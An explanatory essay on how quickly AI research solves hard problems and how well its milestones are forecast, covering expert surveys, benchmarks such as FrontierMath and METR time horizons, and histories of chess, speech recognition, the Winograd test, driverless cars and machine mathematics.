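# How fast AI research solves hard problems, and how well its milestones are forecast

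## What a milestone is, and what it means for progress to be slow

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, translating, driving and holding a conversation. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to predict when machines would reach particular goals, and their predictions have been both far too early and far too late. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when a machine would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Twenty-one months after the survey, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented a machine-made proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, a question open for roughly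 90 years, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

The researchers' forecast may turn out to have been wrong by about 28 years, the gap between the two dates. How badly it missed depends on what counts as solving the problem and on what "about 2054" meant. The proof still has to survive scrutiny, and a date like 2054 is the middle of a wide range of years, some of them early.

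### What makes a milestone checkable

A milestone is a stated achievement by an AI system that people other than its builders can check. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the result was easy to check because the rules of chess determined the winner. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* ranks the September 2026 proof with that match and with the 2012 victory of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in a contest called ImageNet. The proof may be as important as those two results, but it has no score that people can use to check it.

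A milestone that consists of a proof needs a stated judge and a stated time of judgment, because the date it is reached depends on both. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, including Navier–Stokes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*, a solution must appear in a peer-reviewed journal, win acceptance among mathematicians and stand for another two years before the institute will convene a committee. The institute therefore cannot rule on OpenAI's claimed proof before the autumn of 2028. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. That check is much quicker, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem Clay posed. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a discussion draft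 from November, already count Navier–Stokes among the problems that mathematicians have resolved with substantial help from AI.

Small changes in wording also change what counts as reaching a milestone. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, requires that the system work on its own and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the result. With 17 people having answered, the combined forecast gave even odds of this happening by December 2035. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* discusses a looser version, the chance that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" such a problem. If a chatbot gave a mathematician one decisive step, that would satisfy the looser version but not the Metaculus one,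 so a forecaster can give the two questions dates ten years apart without contradicting herself.

Some milestones depend only on what laboratories could do. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if none would choose to. This definition usefully separates technical progress from commercial interest, but nobody can identify the day a machine became able to fold laundry if no one with enough money tried to build one.

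*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The idea is clear enough, but it is even further from a test, because it describes a company's preference, which outsiders would have to guess.

### Three dates that people confuse

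Much public argument about "when AI will arrive" mixes forecasts of different things. The AI Impacts surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the even-odds dates in the December 2024 round were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labour, although one would expect the two to be similar.

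Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and nearly everyone who forecasts it defines it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines it as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, which defined it as AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the 103 researchers who answered, 22.3% said that such a system already exists. The poll was small and online, so it is a poor guide to the field as a whole. Still, it is hard to imagine a fifth of any group of researchers saying the same of HLMI, because HLMI, read literally, would require machines to wire new houses more cheaply than electricians do.

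A forecast of when AI will reach a given benchmark score is a much narrower claim. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. If the forecast is "A model will score 50% on FrontierMath by December", we can check in December whether it was right, but we can't directly infer anything about electricians from the result.

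### Reading a forecast

A forecast is a statement about the future definite enough to turn out wrong, such as "there is a 70% chance that a machine will win this contest by the end of 2030." "AI will transform medicine" is too vague to count. Careful forecasters go further and give a probability distribution over all the possible dates. The one in Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

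The middle figure, 2034, is the median forecast, meaning its author thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before that date as after it. Arrival in 2028 or 2044 would be well within the distribution, though people often misread the median as "AGI will come in 2034".

For a group there is one more step, and it matters for nearly every survey figure in circulation. Grace and colleagues had each respondent supply three pairs of years and probabilities, then fitted a smooth curve through them (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long tail of late dates). If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the chances that the respondents give to the milestone arriving by year t, the group's curve is their average:

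F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half, which can differ from the middle respondent's median date. Suppose three people put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 95%, 50% and 35%. The middle person's median is 2040, but the average chance by 2040 is 60%, so the group's curve reaches one half before 2040. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve-fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

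A single date also doesn't show how wide the spread is. The 2023 group curve put the chance of HLMI at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. People are also unsure individually and disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%.

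### Reading a score

In August 2025 Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The benchmark is therefore close to saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Flat scores after saturation don't show that progress has stopped, because the benchmark can no longer measure further improvement.

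The score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem in a benchmark, a harness that allows one attempt will produce a score of about 20%. If the harness instead allows ten independent attempts and counts a problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the same model will score about 89%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

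Percentages also have no natural meaning outside their own benchmark. A time horizon is meant to avoid this problem by using human working time as the unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series. A model with a three-hour horizon at 80% success completes about four in five of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Most of the forecasters Todd compared himself with expected models to reach that point at the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Time horizons are still hard to convert into milestones. Lifland and colleagues say they do not know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

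### Three senses of "slow"

People who say that AI moves slowly or quickly may mean the years between stating a goal and reaching it, the gain per year on some measure, or the gain per unit of research effort, which is what a funder would care about. Progress can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another.

Imagine that in 1970 somebody sets the goal of writing a program that misreads no more than 2% of handwritten prescriptions. Two researchers work on it for 45 years. Then the problem becomes fashionable. In 2016, 40 researchers work on it, and their number doubles every year until a program meets the goal at the end of 2020.

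| Years | Researchers | Error rate, start to end | Person-years per halving of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–2015 | 2 | 100% to 64% | about 140 |
| 2016 | 40 | 64% to 32% | 40 |
| 2017 | 80 | 32% to 16% | 80 |
| 2018 | 160 | 16% to 8% | 160 |
| 2019 | 320 | 8% to 4% | 320 |
| 2020 | 640 | 4% to 2% | 640 |

The field took fifty years to reach its goal, which seems slow. By the end it was improving very quickly, with errors halving every year, but each halving took twice as much labour as the one before. The last took more than four times as much labour as a halving had in the decades when almost nothing seemed to happen. The two researchers working in those decades were fairly productive, and progress was slow because there were only two of them.

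Each measure can mislead. Elapsed years depend on the starting date, and they can include years when a goal had been written down but nobody was working on it. (A *hard problem* here is a task that researchers named as a goal and that then went unsolved for years or decades.) Gain per year depends on the scale. Todd lists among his own mistakes not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. That rule breaks down near the top of the scale, where 60% cannot double, so there it makes more sense to count halvings of the error, as the table does. Researchers are only one part of effort. Grace and colleagues also asked about funding, training data, better algorithms and cheaper computing, and their respondents thought that all of these had contributed substantially to the past decade's progress.

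### Where the reputation for slowness comes from

Researchers date the field's beginning to a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy and his co-organisers had proposed that a small, well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In the following years, programs played draughts and proved simple theorems, mostly by searching through possibilities under rules people had written, but they worked badly on larger or messier problems. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill judged in a report for Britain's Science Research Council that the field had fallen well short of its promises. British funding shrank, and American military funders became stricter that decade. A second collapse came in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge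 as hand-written rules. Researchers call these collapses AI winters.

The solution was to have programs learn from data. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs fit its training examples. Its victory in 2012 persuaded much of the field to work on such networks. By the end of that decade, laboratories were training far larger networks, called large language models, to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. ChatGPT brought one to the general public in November 2022.

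An AI winter lengthens the wait for a solution by reducing the number of people doing research, so the longer wait doesn't show that the problem has become harder.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories follow one problem from goal to solution, so they are the natural way to count the years it took. They over-represent solved problems, because an open problem has no end date. Measurements repeated over many years show the gain per year, but only for what someone thought to measure, and only until the benchmark saturates. Comparing AI with other sciences requires a shared unit. Papers and researchers are easy to count, but they measure activity better than progress.

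Experiments come closest to showing cause. If researchers give AI tools to a random half of a group of programmers, and the two halves differ in speed by more than chance would produce, the tools caused the difference. The result may not hold for other programmers, other tasks or tools from other years.

Surveys record what people believe, so their results depend on who responds. Portfolio notes that staff of the companies training the most capable models are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws. Grace and colleagues add that their respondents are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill in forecasting. Models replace opinion with explicit assumptions and calculate a date from them. They are most useful for finding which assumption most affects the date. In the model of Lifland and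 colleagues, disagreement about whether the time-horizon trend will speed up can produce vastly different dates. Studies of journals and newspapers show how a claim gains acceptance or publicity, but provide little evidence about the pace of the underlying research.

We can test forecasters only by comparing their forecasts with results, and so far those comparisons cover short spans. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, compared one set of forecasts for 2025 with the results and found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of the same respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks in 2025 is a reason to listen to them, but it is weak evidence about HLMI, which is a far broader milestone that no forecaster has a record of predicting.

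## Five hard problems from stated goal to solution

AI researchers named chess, speech recognition, common sense, driving and mathematics as goals, measured progress on them for years and eventually announced success. The five histories otherwise have little in common. Chess programs improved so steadily that extending a straight line would have predicted much of their progress. On one test of common sense, programs did little better than guessing in 2016 and nearly matched people by the end of 2019.

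### Chess

Claude Shannon gave computer chess its research plan in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He wanted a program about as strong as a good human player. He ruled out perfect play because checking every continuation would take too long. A position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

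Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating which side stands better. His formula gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program picks the move that leads to the best position for its side if the opponent always makes the strongest reply. Deep Blue still used essentially this method in 1997, evaluating roughly 200 million positions per second.

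The measure of playing strength is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player should on average take this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% in games between them. Human ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800, though the group could not trace that figure to a solid source. The best programs were near 2,000 by 1980 and reached 2,902 in 2006 and 3,558 in 2020.

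Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ victory over Kasparov falls in the middle of this series and is barely visible in it. Winning a six-game match doesn't prove that a player is stronger, and AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka passed the highest human rating at the time. Programs on that list play one another, so the comparison with human ratings is rough. Shannon's goal was more modest than beating the champion, and programs had probably met it by the 1980s.

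Progress in chess never really sped up. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found a gain of around 50 rating points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it from faster hardware. She describes a 1970s experiment in which Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, changing only how far ahead they looked. Each extra level added about 200 points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. She also reports an estimate that a program needs to be about six times faster to search one level deeper. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jumps between 1984 and 2018 worth ten years or more of earlier progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years and came when the Swedish group that ran the ratings introduced new computers and a strong new program at the same time.

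A new method did arrive in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself, without a formula from human experts. In a 1950 passage that Scientific American has reprinted, Shannon had written that the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. AlphaZero's method removed that weakness. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws, according to Built In's *The Evolution of Chess AI*. That is only 64% of the points, or a lead of about 100 Elo. At 50 Elo a year, AlphaZero was about two years ahead of schedule.

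Conventional programs kept improving too. In the forum post *Progress over the last 18 years*, Banks, who helps run one of the rating lists, counted a gain of 950 points for programs on a single processor.

Nobody yet knows whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw. The larger disappointment was that chess didn't "act as a wedge" into other problems, such as translation and logical deduction, as Shannon had expected. Searching millions of chess positions turned out to be of little use for translation.

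### Speech recognition

In 1971 the American defence research agency, now called DARPA, began funding a five-year effort to build systems that could understand connected speech. The target was a 1,000-word vocabulary, several cooperative speakers and errors on fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, partly because speakers had to keep to a small artificial grammar, unlike people in ordinary telephone conversations.

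Researchers therefore moved on to real conversation. Their standard test became Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone calls between strangers, and their measure was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds and N the number the speaker said. IBM's system had an error rate of about 43% in 1995 and about 15% in 2004. IBM reached 8% in 2015, and Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017. The error rate fell by about 11% a year from 1995 to 2004, 6% a year from 2004 to 2015 and 20% a year from 2015 to 2017.

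The slowest stretch ended because researchers changed the method. Older recognisers matched sounds to words with a statistical model built from many bell curves. In 2011 Frank Seide and his colleagues at Microsoft replaced that model with a deep neural network, trained on the same 300 or so hours of speech. The error rate on one set of phone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a drop of about a third. Researchers had celebrated much smaller gains in the years before.

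The date when machines matched people at transcribing speech depends on which transcribers they are compared with. In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its system had matched the 5.9% error rate it had measured for professional transcribers. IBM then tested transcribers more carefully and measured 5.1%, which Microsoft matched in 2017.

Researchers had also tried to work out how much data a perfect recogniser would need. Grace reproduces a 2003 extrapolation by Roger Moore for broadcast news, where errors had been falling by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a given factor. Extending that trend to zero errors gave between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours in 2022, and it still makes mistakes. Whisper isn't a strict test of the extrapolation, because its recordings were more varied and its method was different.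 But the trend has to level off before it reaches zero, because some speech is too garbled for anyone to transcribe.

Parity on Switchboard did not extend to all speech. In 2020, more than three years after the first announcement of parity, Allison Koenecke and her colleagues at Stanford ran interviews with Americans through five commercial speech recognition systems. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

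### The Winograd Schema test

In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example of a sentence that a program could not understand by grammar alone: "The city councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councillors, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Readers understand both versions without noticing the ambiguity, because they know how councillors and demonstrators usually behave.

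Hector Levesque turned such pairs into a test in 2011, and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They offered it as an alternative to Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A chatbot can get through a conversation by changing the subject, but in this test it must choose one of two answers. Guessing scores 50%, and people score above 90%.

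At the first public contest, in 2016, the best entry scored 58% in a preliminary round of similar questions. In 2018, Google researchers reported that language models scored about 64% on Levesque's collection. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% in February 2019, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90% that November.

Hardly any of this progress came from work on common sense. Earlier entrants had tried to supply programs with facts and rules about the world. The language models had instead learned to resolve pronouns while being trained to predict words. The Allen Institute's team then trained its model further on tens of thousands of new puzzles of the same kind.

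The team had filtered out of the new puzzles any sentence whose wording gave the answer away, for instance because one of the two nouns usually appears near the key word. On the filtered set, called WinoGrande, people scored 94% and the best model 79%. So part of the 90% on the original test probably came from word associations, which Levesque had hoped to exclude. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which accepts that machines had beaten their test but denies that the machines had common sense.

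### Driverless cars

In 2000, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. To help meet it, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across a stretch of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out on the 142-mile course in March 2004, and the best of them travelled a little over seven miles.

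DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. This time five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Stanley had learned from a human driver which ground was safe to cross, while many rivals relied on hand-written rules. Two years later, six vehicles finished a race through a mock town with traffic. Google started its own self-driving car project in 2009, which became the company Waymo.

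The race made the problem look closer to solved than it was, because finishing a race takes only one good run. A car that fails once every 132 miles on average has a better than one-in-three chance of completing Stanley's course. In a taxi service that gave 400,000 five-mile rides a week, cars with the same failure rate would fail about 15,000 times a week. To get from the race to the taxi service, engineers had to make failures thousands of times rarer, and that progress was harder for outsiders to see than a race win.

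California made companies report how often their test drivers had to take over from the software. Waymo averaged about 1,200 miles per takeover in 2015, 5,100 in 2016, 11,000 in 2018 and 30,000 in 2020. In 2021 the figure fell to about 8,000, probably because Waymo was by then doing much more of its testing in San Francisco, where the streets are harder. Companies also had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. Miles per takeover is therefore a poor way to compare cities or companies, but a rise as large as Waymo's from 2015 to 2020 probably reflects real improvement.

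In October 2020, Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. It was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week across six American metropolitan areas.

In October 2023 a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the service the following year. Waymo's cars operated only within chosen areas of chosen cities, with remote staff to give guidance when the software could not resolve a situation. Building a car that can drive wherever a competent person can, in any weather, is still an open problem.

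### Mathematics

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program called the Logic Theorist, which went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. People had already proved these theorems. Two years later, Simon and Newell stated the real goal, which was for a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra from the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. The conjecture can be stated in one line and suited a program that combined equations very quickly. Most of mathematics isn't like that, and EQP's proof wasn't followed by a large number of new theorems.

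The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students, provided a more regular test. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems, after people had translated them into the formal language Lean. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. One solution took three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems within the time limit, working from the questions in ordinary language. Each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Between the two contests, laboratories had become much better at training language models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers.

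FrontierMath was meant to stay difficult for longer. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems that could take experts weeks to solve. Models submit each answer as a short computer program. The table gives the best scores at six dates. The last column converts each score into odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed.

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Solved per problem missed |
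|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | best at launch | about 5% | 0.05 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.15 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 0.23 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (corrected set) | 7 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected set) | 40 |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the October score, which staff obtained by typing the problems into a web page and marking the answers by hand. The November score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the March score from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the June score from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's blog. The technology site QbitAI reported the first and last scores, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last one up to 98%.

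These scores are not quite comparable. In November 2025 Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text for thinking, because they kept reaching the limit. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in an early test, but the connection failed on eight of the 48 problems, and such failures generally counted as wrong answers.

The errors in the benchmark matter more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, and the final figure was 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. So 19 of the original 50 were flawed, and a perfect mathematician might have scored far below 100%. Much of the rise from 38% to 88% must have come from fixing the test.

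The same errors may explain an earlier misjudgement. When GPT-5 was new, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many attempts at the easier tiers to see which problems any model could ever solve. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems between them, and all but one of those had also been solved in other runs. The recorded answers to some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably wrong.

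OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, so readers may suspect cheating. In the March results, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not. With so few problems the difference may be luck, but cheating would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI could see.

Open problems, by contrast, have no known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős in the standard catalogue, of which 652 are still unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of the more interesting and difficult unsolved ones and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra, which had just scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two (3%). Todd says he had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. These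 results suggest the gap is still wide, at least at $300 a problem. OpenAI has claimed far more new results for an unreleased model, and mathematicians are still checking them.

### Steady gains that looked sudden

Two of these histories look more abrupt than they were. If a chess program gains 50 rating points a year, it takes eight years to go from 200 points below the world champion to 200 points above, and its expected score against the champion rises from 24% to 76%. Someone who only followed the matches would have seen machines lose for decades and then win nearly everything within a few years, even though the program improved no faster in those eight years than in the previous twenty.

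FrontierMath scores show a similar pattern when converted to odds. The rise from 5% to 19% multiplied the odds by more than four in four months. The rise from 88% to 97.6%, between June and September 2026, multiplied them by five or six in three months. The pace increased somewhat, and the corrections and larger allowances make the two periods harder to compare. Still, the models were already improving very quickly when their scores were low enough to seem reassuring.

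Speech recognition had a true break in results in 2011, and image recognition had one a year later. In an email that Grace quotes, the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun recalled the astonishment when AlexNet made errors on 15% of images and everyone else on 25%. He also pointed out that AlexNet used his own decades-old method plus a few tricks. The improvement came from a large collection of images and a very efficient program for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week. A break in results can therefore come from an old method that has become practical to use.

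Anyone who extended the trend from just before such a break would have made a very inaccurate forecast. In 2013, using data mostly from earlier years, Grace concluded that machine learning was making "steeply diminishing progress" in percentage accuracy. A researcher she quotes complained that programs for extracting facts from text were still at about 60% after at least twenty years of study. Both descriptions were fair at the time. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* now repeats her findings but warns that nobody has updated them for the faster progress that followed.

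The Winograd test is harder to classify. Its scores jumped because researchers began using language models from another part of the field, but those models had been improving gradually at predicting words. Driverless cars instead had their sudden success first, in 2005, followed by fifteen years of small gains before the public could hail one.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." The historian Pamela McCorduck noticed the same pattern across the field's early decades. Shannon predicted in 1950, before the field had a name, that a machine that played chess well would force people either to admit that machines might think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

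After 1997, many people narrowed their idea of thought to exclude calculation, which they said was all Deep Blue did. They had a point. Before Deep Blue, one could reasonably believe that anything able to beat Kasparov could also plan a holiday or follow an argument. Deep Blue could do neither, which showed that playing chess well doesn't require those abilities. Similarly, the WinoGrande results gave an independent reason to doubt that a high score on the Winograd test meant common sense. Revising a standard in response to such evidence is sensible, but revising it only because a machine has met it is a bias.

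Either way, the effect makes the field look slower than it was. Suppose researchers in 1960 list ten things that machines cannot do. Every decade they solve three, strike them off and add three harder ones. After fifty years they have solved fifteen problems, but the list still has ten items, so anyone who judges the field by the list will conclude that it has made no progress. Software that reads printed text or plans a delivery route began as AI research, but most people no longer call it AI.

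Funding made this worse during the AI winters, when some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it put off sponsors, so their successes appeared under other names. Since ChatGPT the incentive has reversed, and companies now attach the label to ordinary products, which could make the field's progress look faster than it is.

### What five case histories leave out

These five problems are famous, so they are not a fair sample. Grace warns that the problems people talk about may be those where progress was unusually fast or unusually slow. Her report gives an example from programs that decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. In regular competitions, their performance improved by 5% to 15% a year. But one researcher's collection of examples, meant to show how far the field had come, included a problem that took more than 3,000 seconds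 in 1994 and 0.21 seconds two years later. That example alone would suggest that the whole field had become thousands of times faster. The same collection included a problem called c6288, which no program finished within the time limit at any of the dates he listed.

Choosing problems that have a score is another kind of selection, because researchers can work towards a number, and what they measure tends to improve faster than what they don't. Speech recognition improved much more reliably on Switchboard, as measured by word error rate, than it did on phones used by elderly people in noisy kitchens.

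Leaving out the unsolved problems also makes hard problems look quicker to solve than they are. Imagine that researchers set ten problems in 1970. They solve five, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and the other five are still open in 2026. The solved problems took 30 years on average, but the median for all ten is more than 50 years, and nobody yet knows how much more. When patients are still alive at the end of a trial, medical statisticians record each as having lived at least a certain number of years. An open problem should likewise be recorded as taking at least as long as it has been open.

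## What long series of measurements show about the pace

Speech researchers used Switchboard for more than twenty years, but newer tests stop being useful much sooner. GLUE, a set of tasks in understanding written English, came out in April 2018, and within 14 months a program had outscored people. On its harder successor, SuperGLUE, this took 20 months. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, came out in August 2024, and 18 months later OpenAI announced that the test no longer measured coding ability. The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted 14 months.

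A test with such a short life can't show whether AI is improving faster than it did ten years ago, or help predict the distant future. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of a 2035 model, because tests hard enough to challenge it don't exist yet. Measuring pace over a long period requires a scale that covers both GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely keep a paragraph coherent, and models that write whole programs.

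### Human working time as the unit

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon on the reasoning that AI systems fail at long jobs mainly because they struggle to string many actions together, and less often because they lack the skill for a single step.

To find a model's horizon, METR first times people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR treats it as a two-hour task. When it has no reliable times, METR uses estimates. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in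 which each repair exposes another fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

The model then makes six attempts at each task, in a harness that gives it tools, and a program marks the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

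Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The predicted chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. For 80% success, (t/h)ᵇ must equal one quarter, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

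### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| December 2024 | o1 | about 40 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

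The figures for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Those for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January.

The horizon METR measures doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days for models released since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year and the second by 17, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting date. It also depends on the tasks. On METR's older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which fell to 89 after METR added long tasks, repaired or removed faulty ones and changed its testing software. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* puts the doubling time at 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file up to April 2026.

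In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. It had used too much regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow. When a model solves most of the suite, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated the newest models' horizons most. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14½ hours to 12.

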